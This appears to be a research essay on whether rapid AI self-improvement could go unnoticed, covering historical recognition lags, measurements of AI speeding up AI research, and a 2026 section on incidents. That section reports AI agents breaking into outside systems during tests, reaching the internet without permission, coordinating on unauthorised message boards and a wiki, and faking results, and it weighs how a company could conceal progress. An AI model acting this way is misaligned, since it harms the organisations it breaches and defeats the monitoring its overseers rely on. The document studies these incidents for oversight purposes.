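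Even perfect annual statistics might not have helped much. Annual growth rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Suppose harvests typically pushed output 3 per cent above or below its trend, and each effect lasted only a year. An economist who knew the old growth rate exactly would have needed about 17 years of data to be reasonably sure of the change (two standard errors). If each shock had instead shifted output permanently, the economist would have needed about 400 years. In fact, Britain had no national accounts, and it held its first census only in 1801.

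Other historians argue that people at the time did notice. Maxine Berg has shown how intensely economists and the public argued about machinery after 1815. Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his book in 1821, conceding that machines could harm workers. In a 1992 article, Berg and Pat Hudson criticised the focus on slow national growth and argued that national accounts are a poor way to look for a fundamental break in the economy. They seem right, since workers could see that a machine had taken over their trade without any national statistics.

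So the recognition lag depends on who had to recognise what:

| Year | Who recognised what | Years after 1760 |
|---|---|---|
| 1768 | Lancashire spinners see a threat to their living and attack James Hargreaves's spinning machines | 8 |
| 1814 | The statistician Patrick Colquhoun finds thirty years of growth in manufacturing almost beyond belief | 54 |
| 1829 | The essayist Thomas Carlyle names his time the "Age of Machinery" | 69 |
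| 1837 | The French economist Adolphe Blanqui writes of an industrial revolution | 77 |
| 1845 | Friedrich Engels describes a revolution that has changed the whole of society | 85 |
| 1884 | Arnold Toynbee's published lectures make the term common in English | 124 |

Roughly, the workers most directly affected recognised the Industrial Revolution in less than ten years, attentive writers took 50 to 85 years, and the English took over a century to adopt a common name for it. Counting from 1780 instead of 1760 would take 20 years off the estimates for writers and for the common name. The spinners recognised much less than Engels did, though. They knew that a machine threatened their work, but not that output would go on growing for two centuries.

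These lags can't be applied directly to AI, because the Industrial Revolution is better evidence that a slow transformation can go unrecognised for decades than that a fast one can. At 5 per cent a decade, productivity rose by about 30 per cent between 1760 and Colquhoun's remark in 1814. An economy growing at Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent a year would grow by that much in about a year and a half. Recognition would still take some time, however large the change, because people have to agree on how to describe it.

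### Shalizi's claim and Jacobs's reply

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argues that the Industrial Revolution was itself the singularity, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He makes the case in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, a short blog post that he introduced as a "semi-crank pet notion". He says the long nineteenth century fits all the usual descriptions of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially and in ways that even geniuses failed to predict. Human life changed profoundly, distance shrank, and people embraced the fusion of humanity and machines. Vast inhuman systems for processing information also appeared, which Shalizi identifies as markets and bureaucracies.

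Shalizi calls the upheaval "plainly, even intrusively" visible in the past and asks why science fiction keeps putting the singularity in the future. In his account, people saw the change but have not recognised it as the singularity.

Smith, Malthus and Ricardo are good evidence for Shalizi's point about prediction. DeLong (2017), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, adds that working life has become almost unrecognisable even in the oldest professions. But DeLong's account of the change continues to 2010, and American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s, so 1918 seems an odd end date for the singularity. By Nordhaus's definition, there was no singularity, because growth never came close to 20 per cent a year.

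Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, objects that no past transition was a strict singularity, because new norms and institutions eventually brought each one under control. This doesn't really answer Shalizi, whose claim is about prediction. Parliament could limit factory working hours without any idea what factories would be making fifty years later.

The more serious problem is that Shalizi leaves out greater-than-human intelligence. Markets and bureaucracies can do things that no individual can, but Shalizi himself writes that they are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". He is right that the Industrial Revolution had many of the features associated with a singularity, but it lacked the one that Good and Vinge cared about most. His post works better as a warning about loose definitions. If a description of the singularity also fits the railway age,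 showing that it fits the present is not enough to show that a singularity has begun.

In a reply for The New Atlantis, the humanities professor Alan Jacobs called Shalizi's post beautifully put but rejected its conclusion. He argued that if a singularity can happen without our noticing, or if people can debate whether it happened, it can't be the one its worshippers hope for. "The unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all," he wrote. In theology, the eschaton is the end of history, when God's plan is complete.

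Jacobs is right about the hopes. Someone who is waiting for their mind to expand a million times over, as Kurzweil predicts, will know without being told whether it has happened.

His argument is weaker when applied to every kind of singularity. Machines could take over AI research inside one company long before anyone's hopes came true, and the public would have nothing to recognise yet. Debate about whether a singularity has happened is also weak evidence that it hasn't. Historians still disagree about how sudden the Industrial Revolution was, and some have doubted that it deserves the name, but nobody disputes that Britain moved away from farming and hand spinning.

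## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI systems could do much of AI research before national statistics showed any effect, so measuring the systems and the companies that build them is more direct. Several groups publish measurements of what the systems can do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also published figures on how much of their own research the systems do.

People disagree about what these measurements would have to show because they define recursive self-improvement differently. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, observed in a research note that some people use the term for any feedback from AI models to their successors, while others reserve it for growth that needs no human help. Under the looser definition, using a chatbot to fix a bug in training code already counts. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a more useful test. A system must help build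 a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that achieves more with the same resources and information. These gains must also continue from each system to the next.

A measurement can easily capture only the pace of AI progress or only AI's share of the research. Progress might speed up because companies bought more chips, without help from AI, and AI systems might do more and more of the research without progress getting any faster.

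### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR has people with the relevant expertise do the tasks and records how long they take. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then runs each AI system about eight times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One can write the curve as

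P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. If h is two hours and β is 1, the system completes half of the two-hour tasks, 80 per cent of the half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of the eight-hour tasks.

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have sped up since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March METR corrected an error that had inflated some recent values by up to a fifth, and later estimates are closer to four months. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 a year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four. Progress on these tasks has clearly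 sped up, though the figures don't show why.

They also can't show whether it has sped up again since the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Locating the horizon on the curve requires both successes and failures, and a system that completes nearly all the longest tasks fails too rarely for that.

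Suppose the true horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview. Six months later, it would be about 45 hours if it kept doubling every four months, or 128 hours if it sped up to doubling every two. METR's tasks could not distinguish these cases. Longer tasks could, but a single 128-hour task takes a skilled person more than three working weeks, and METR would need many of them.

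Even a perfect measurement of programming ability would only partly show how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a test suite of over a hundred software tasks, but AI research also involves choosing which experiments to run and waiting for them to finish. A system could therefore become much better at programming without speeding up research nearly as much.

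### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and has no fixed ceiling, because Epoch can add harder benchmarks as old ones become too easy. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability from the pattern of scores, so it can place models on one scale even if they took different tests. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The increase of about 16 points a year is close to the rate of about 15 that Epoch had estimated for the period since 2024.

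The index had risen only about half as fast before April 2024. The timing of the change makes AI systems an unlikely cause. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers. He doubts that these tools sped up anyone at an AI company before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex appeared in late 2025. He suggests instead that companies were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low base, which would produce a temporary acceleration.

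Anthropic's criterion for a dramatic speed-up is a sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress. The 2024 acceleration on Epoch's index came close to meeting it, probably with very little help from AI. A doubling is therefore good evidence of recursive self-improvement only if researchers can rule out ordinary causes.

A doubling would also take some time to show up. Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year and the pace doubles to 30. After three months, the frontier would have risen 7.5 points instead of 3.75, putting it less than 4 points above the old trend. But a single new model has raised the record by almost 6 points before, so someone looking at the chart then could not tell whether the pace had doubled or one company had just released an unusually good model.

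Even this example is generous, because it assumes that everything behind the index speeds up. Companies also improve their models by training them with more computing power, which AI researchers can't conjure up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an estimate that implies about 15 index points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, which would account for 9 or 10 of the 15 points. If better algorithms supply the other 5 and AI doubles only that part, the index rises by 20 points a year instead of 30:

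| Time since the change | Old trend | Points above trend if all progress doubles | Points above trend if only algorithmic progress doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | +3.75 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 6 months | +7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 12 months | +15 | 15 | 5 |

The gap exceeds 6 points after about five months if all progress doubles in speed, but this takes more than fourteen months if only algorithmic progress does. These figures are rough because good data on training compute since 2024 are scarce. But they suggest that AI could double the speed of algorithmic research for a year without this being obvious from the index.

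The index can still rule out a doubling in the pace of all progress in March 2026, which should have raised the frontier to about 174 by September, when it was at 167. A doubling that began in July would have raised it only to about 169, too close to the actual figure to rule out. The index also can't include models that companies haven't let outsiders test. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them.

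Whether Mythos Preview looks like an acceleration depends on the benchmarks used. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outside estimates put the model on trend on Epoch's index, but that it represented about six months of progress in roughly two on Anthropic's own version. His best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more coding and autonomous tasks, while scores at the top of Epoch's depend mainly on mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's version more closely because coding and autonomous work matter more for starting a feedback loop. That seems reasonable, but Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. So even if the jump on Anthropic's index was real, it may not have been a sign of recursive self-improvement.

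Newer scores are also inconclusive. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines several benchmarks. The best score in late September was 58. It is hard to tell whether a seven-point gain in about two months is unusually fast, because Artificial Analysis had introduced a new version of its index only in early September, so there was no long trend on the same tests for comparison.

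### What the companies report about their own research

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that doing so requires direct evidence from inside companies. The best-known figure of this kind is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads". Anthropic put this share at 26 per cent in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget), up from under 1 per cent in February.

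This is a striking rise, but it measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Anthropic's staff lead 100 projects and Claude leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have taken on, Claude leads 26 per cent of the projects, but research has sped up by at most 35 per cent, and hardly at all if the extra projects are unimportant. The figure also leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead, which may be substantial. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, with humans supervising the research, so the ratings could also change when the models do.

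Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Under that assumption, all of his models implied that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

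A simple version, which is not Kwa's own calculation, shows what the result depends on. Let research output be

code^s × (everything else)^(1−s),

where s is the importance of code in research. If code rises eightfold, everything else stays the same and s is a third, output exactly doubles. If s is a tenth, output rises by only 23 per cent. And if the new code is so long-winded that eight times as many lines do only four times as much, output rises by 59 per cent even when s is a third. The number of lines is easy to count, but the importance and quality of the code are not.

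Anthropic has also tested judgement by comparing Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. This is more relevant to recursive self-improvement than lines of code, because deciding what to try next is one of the tasks most likely to keep requiring humans. But a single better choice may save an hour or a month, so it is hard to tell from the percentage how much faster research becomes.

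In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) adds that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A company using such systems may get more done, but it may also spend more time explaining tasks and checking results. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would be more informative if the company said in advance how much faster its research should then be.

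OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. It presumably gave them more compute because it found them useful. But the figure means little without the starting share, since a rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would also be a hundredfold increase.

### Why researchers' impressions are poor evidence

People who use AI every day may misjudge whether it speeds up their work. The best-known evidence for this is a randomised trial by METR in 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who knew their software projects well. The developers listed tasks they needed to do, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers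 had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20 per cent.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because AI models have improved a great deal since early 2025 and METR's follow-up suggested that developers had probably begun to benefit from them. But METR considered the follow-up's estimates unreliable, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and either stayed out of the study or held back tasks for which they especially wanted it. Developers' enthusiasm for AI can therefore make its effect harder for researchers to measure, as well as harder for the developers themselves to judge.

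The gap between developers' impressions and their measured results is more lasting evidence. Developers thought tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, but the tasks took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive. If they overestimated by the same factor, the true figure would be about 2.7. There is no particular reason to expect the same error with a different model and different people, but the developers' error shows why the staff's estimate should not be treated as a measurement.

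Companies have nevertheless used such impressions in their safety assessments. By early 2026, Anthropic's models did so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests were no longer informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February report based its conclusion about the risks of automated research mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In an earlier version of the review, METR (2026) said the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing the small sample, the wording and its own research on how badly people answer such questions. It also objected that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. A survey that asks whether a model can replace a researcher could miss that speedup.

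### Whether the feedback is strong enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, is the most careful attempt to combine these measurements. It asks whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if companies stop adding people and computing power. This excludes the most obvious ordinary causes of faster progress. The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds one:

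- the return to research, which is the quantity r from the debate about an intelligence explosion
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index
- the number of index points gained from a given proportional improvement in algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of compute on index scores at 6.5. Each additional index point must therefore raise the productivity of AI research by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

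They then compare this with the gains since February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If staff really became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

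This conclusion is probably right given the available numbers, but it isn't secure. The 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year. If the first 8 points brought no gain and the last 8 brought all of it, each recent point added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. In one of the cited estimates, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, so even the average would exceed it.

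Other errors would overstate the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's productivity, and human labour is only one input to research, so the gain in research effort should be smaller. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If productivity doubled over 16 points, the gain would be only 4 or 5 per cent a point. At that rate, the feedback is well below the threshold unless the return to research is much higher than Cunningham and colleagues assume.

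In their models, AI research could also accelerate without leading to an explosion. AI might improve only some of the algorithms that go into a model, and progress would then stall because of the rest, as in Thorstad's example of a bottleneck. For a while, this would look the same as the start of an explosion. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues find such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and it would be harder to see from outside because it would barely affect broad indices or economic output.

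Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he examined the laboratories' own charts and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If newer models do better on general benchmarks but not on real research, then the link from capability to research is weak. Cunningham and colleagues found this link the hardest to measure, so Naam's point is a serious one. But flat results on one company's tasks could also mean that the remaining tasks were too hard for every model so far, in which case scores might later rise suddenly.

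*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, explains why progress might stay close to linear even when AI does much of the work. As companies add agents and compute, they lose more of the effort to repetition and friction. The steady rise of Epoch's index is consistent with this explanation, with the ordinary view that AI is just another useful research tool, and, so far, with an explosion that began in the summer of 2026.

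CSET warns that more data may not resolve the disagreement, because people with different assumptions about how research works can interpret the same data differently. Suppose AI leads half of Anthropic's research next year and the pace of progress stays the same. Someone who expects an explosion could say that the remaining human tasks are holding progress back, while someone who doesn't could say that automation has failed to speed it up. To settle this, they would have to agree beforehand on how much acceleration a given amount of automation should produce.

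METR's note is similarly cautious about the paper's result. Its two authors, who also worked on the paper, don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They want companies to release more data, and the paper lists what would help, including figures for spending on experiments and on running AI researchers. The paper also suggests randomised trials of how much a more capable model adds to productivity. Opus 4.8 scores one index point more than Opus 4.7, so a company could assign the two models to research teams at random and see whether the newer one made them 15 per cent more productive. The trial would have to be large to detect such a small difference, and it would have to measure finished research instead of lines of code or the teams' own impressions.

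## How long AI incidents went undetected or undisclosed

AI companies can release data only on activity they have noticed themselves. In 2026, AI agents from several developers got into other organisations' computer systems during training or tests, and the developers took between a few days and several months to find out. Some then waited weeks before telling anyone. These delays are direct evidence of how long important AI activity can go unnoticed, though none of the incidents was an intelligence explosion.

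The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Another was a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer learned | Affected party learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July | Week of 13 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) |
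| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 11 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's Claude models breach three organisations in misconfigured tests | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies in a test | May | Late July at the latest | | 18 September |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board | About two months, including June | | June (saw the edits) | By 7 September |

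### Failure to detect

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion the company had detected earlier that week. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 actions by an autonomous AI system but did not know whose model was behind them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

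The operation was large and hard to overlook. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated it for Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

Much earlier, in late May, one team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal server. The leaders who handled the resulting security incident did not know about the message board, so they repaired the server and let the tests resume. People saw something without recognising what it was. Insiders also did not all know the same things, since one team's observation took almost eight weeks to reach the people who needed it.

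In the Medicare case, OpenAI discovered the breach up to 55 days later, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review old records. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had not noticed anything. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency.

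Anthropic took longer to discover its incidents. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July in response to OpenAI's disclosure. It went through 141,006 test runs and had found all three incidents by the next day, about three months after the earliest of them. The two affected organisations it could initially reach had not noticed anything. In four of the runs, the model had written in its reasoning that the system it had reached was real, so Anthropic had the evidence all along but nobody had read it.

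The activity that lasted weeks tended to attract attention without a special review. OpenAI's agents overloaded a server less than two months after leaving their first message, and the wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. The Medicare breach took place early one morning, and Anthropic's three incidents involved only six runs. Both companies found these brief events only by searching old records. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but longer activity plausibly gives people more chances to notice it.

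### Delay in disclosing

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it was involved, and Anthropic published its findings six days after identifying its incidents. The other disclosures took much longer.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there read the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the problem on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard about it on 19 September, and the Prime Minister announced it on 24 September, 98 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to report it to the agency. The government told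 the public 14 days after OpenAI's email.

Kwon said OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts. The victim agency wasn't eager for publicity either. Its head of cybersecurity planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without mutual consent. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that OpenAI's new reporting framework, published on 16 September, puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track". There can be good security reasons for this, but the public may hear about these cases last.

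Google did not plan to announce the Gemini incidents. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular, the firm that ran the test, told all the affected AI developers about the problem in late July. Google saw no need for a public statement because, in its view, its safety checks had worked and the model had stopped itself. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google confirmed the incidents only after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

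*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Beatrice Nolan, Fortune, 2026) describes more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a largely dormant programming site. The edits were poorly concealed, as about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Independent researchers pieced the story together, and unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks but that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and it confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it.

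Nolan adds that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the worst incidents within two days. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when it received it. European officials may therefore have known about the incident before the public did.

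Even after a disclosure, outsiders may have to wait for the full story. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the public learned on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's first statement, that OpenAI's agents had also broken into the account of a customer of the cloud company Modal. Incident databases can take even longer to add an entry. The OECD incident monitor's entry on Anthropic's three breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, a month after Anthropic's announcement.

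### Incidents that nobody has found

The table omits incidents that nobody has discovered, so its lags are probably shorter than those of AI incidents in general. Suppose half of all incidents become known after one month and half after a year. If the first incidents happened in January, a list compiled that September would include only one-month lags, although the true average is six and a half months.

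These lags are also weak evidence of how quickly developers usually find incidents, because one discovery led to others. Anthropic and OpenAI both started reviewing old records because of the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face's security team had missed the attack, or if it had happened in October instead of July, the Medicare breach and Anthropic's three incidents might have gone undetected for months longer.

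OpenAI's search has found many more cases than the famous ones. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September the company had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity". Its review covers about 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack is still the most severe case it has found. Victims are more likely to notice severe attacks, so the undiscovered ones are probably less severe on average, which is mildly reassuring.

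Outsiders have found some incidents too. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. But outsiders usually see only what a company lets them see. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack mostly covered a single week and excluded both the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation (METR, 2026).

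With better access, outsiders could estimate how many incidents everyone has missed. Suppose two groups search the same records independently, each finds 40 incidents, and 20 of these are on both lists. Each group found half of the incidents on the other's list, which suggests that it found about half of all incidents, so the total is about 80. Together the groups found 60, so they missed about 20. The true number would probably be higher, because an incident that is hard for one group to find is usually hard for the other too.

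### Whether a company could hide rapid progress

Unlike a break-in, a research breakthrough inside a company has no victim who might notice it, so some people worry that companies could use unreleased models to make rapid progress in secret.

The capability gap between a company's internal models and its released ones can widen even if the company doesn't delay releases any longer than before. Suppose it releases each model six months after first using it internally, and capability on some measure doubles every four months. Its best internal model is then 2.8 times as capable as its best released one. If AI speeds up research so that capability doubles every two months, the same delay makes the internal model eight times as capable. Outsiders would still see the faster pace, but six months late. To hide it for longer, the company would have to keep lengthening the delay or stop releasing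 its best models.

Among these incidents, the main model behind the Hugging Face attack is the closest example of an AI advance going unnoticed. OpenAI began training it in May or June and never intended to release it. The public learned that it existed on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) described it as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack. Without the attack, outsiders might never have heard of it. This shows that a company can keep one of its most capable models unknown to the public for several weeks. Hiding an intelligence explosion would be a much larger concealment, and OpenAI describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

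A software explosion would need no new data centres, and outsiders can't easily tell what a company's existing chips are doing. This weakens the usual argument that rapid progress would be noticed because it needs computing power, electricity, staff and money, all of which leave traces. People know that OpenAI is using about 7,000 processors to review its old records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, because OpenAI told them. It could presumably have used the same processors for secret research without anyone outside noticing.

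A company with far better models would find it harder to keep its revenue at a normal level. It could earn a great deal by selling the models or what they produce, but customers would then see what the models could do. If it kept them to itself, it would still have to pay for them while competitors caught up with the models it did sell. It might accept this for a few months to get further ahead, but investors would probably start asking questions if this lasted years.

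A large staff also makes secrecy difficult. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in any given month, independently of the others. A secret known to 200 people then has a 9 per cent chance of lasting a year, compared with 79 per cent for one known to 20. OpenAI seems closer to the 200-person case. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which relays a Reuters investigation from November 2026, reports that employees with access to a shared code store could read technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access.

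Large groups have sometimes kept secrets for much longer. Thousands of people worked on British codebreaking during the Second World War, and the public did not learn about it until the 1970s. But wartime secrecy laws bound them, and the government was not selling a product. More worryingly, AI itself could make secrecy easier. If AI systems take over most of the research, fewer people at a company need to know about it, and the number could fall from 200 to 20 just as the secret becomes important.

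So it seems plausible that a company could hide a sharp acceleration for several months, especially if few people were involved. But the incidents of 2026 are poor evidence that anyone could hide a lasting transformation for years. They were separate events, and several ended within days, whereas a transformation would keep producing new products, expenses, accidents and people who could reveal it. The delays in detecting or disclosing the incidents also aren't much evidence that a hidden intelligence explosion is already under way, since companies that don't read their own records would miss break-ins like these whether or not their research was accelerating.

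## When humans and machines would count as one system

A company can hide rapid progress only while its staff keep quiet, but a human-machine merger could go unnoticed without being kept secret. The people who merged would take part in it every day, yet they might not notice it if becoming one system with a machine felt no different from using it a lot.

Whether people could tell that they had merged with machines depends on what makes two things one system. A merger, as defined at the start, produces a single mind, agent or organism. Philosophers, biologists and consciousness researchers have proposed different tests for this, and a person and their phone can pass one and fail another.

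### The extended mind

The easiest test to pass is known as the parity principle, under which a process counts as thinking if people would count it as thinking inside the head. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) use this rule in *The Extended Mind* to argue that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Imagining a 90-degree turn takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the rotation button takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it helps them think. If a brain implant did the same job, most people would count it as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

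Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook, looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, which would make the notebook part of his mind.

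According to *Enacting Media*, a tool must be reliable, accessible and trustworthy to count as one system with its user. Otto's notebook meets these conditions because he always carries it, can easily find things in it and trusts what he reads there. Clark and Chalmers also considered requiring that Otto had consciously accepted the information in the past, but they were unsure whether a belief needs this.

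The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that a thing does not become part of the mind just by being coupled to it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, but nobody concludes that the bending extends into the room. They also argued that the words in a notebook have meaning only because people agree on it, whereas thoughts have meaning without such an agreement.

Clark replied that coupling is not supposed to make a notebook think, and that a single neuron doesn't think either. Otto's close connection to his notebook matters because it lets the notebook function as memory within the larger system.

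This answers the thermostat example, but the dispute then depends on how one describes what memory does. The notebook qualifies as memory if memory only has to store an address and later guide someone to it, but not if memory must also blend similar events and fade with time, as human memory does. Adams and Clark could therefore agree about everything Otto does and still disagree about whether the notebook is part of his mind.

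In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) applies the same outlook to systems such as chatbots. He argues that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". On this view, the merger with AI is real, but it continues something humans have always done. Clark and Chalmers suggest that language may have evolved partly to let people extend their thinking into the world.

The original conditions give odd results for chatbots. Someone who carries one everywhere, consults it constantly and accepts its answers without checking meets the first three. Someone who checks every answer fails the condition of trust, however much the chatbot improves their work. By these three conditions, only the careless user has merged with the machine. The fourth condition requires that the user has already accepted the information in the past, so it would exclude most chatbot answers for both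 users, who are reading them for the first time.

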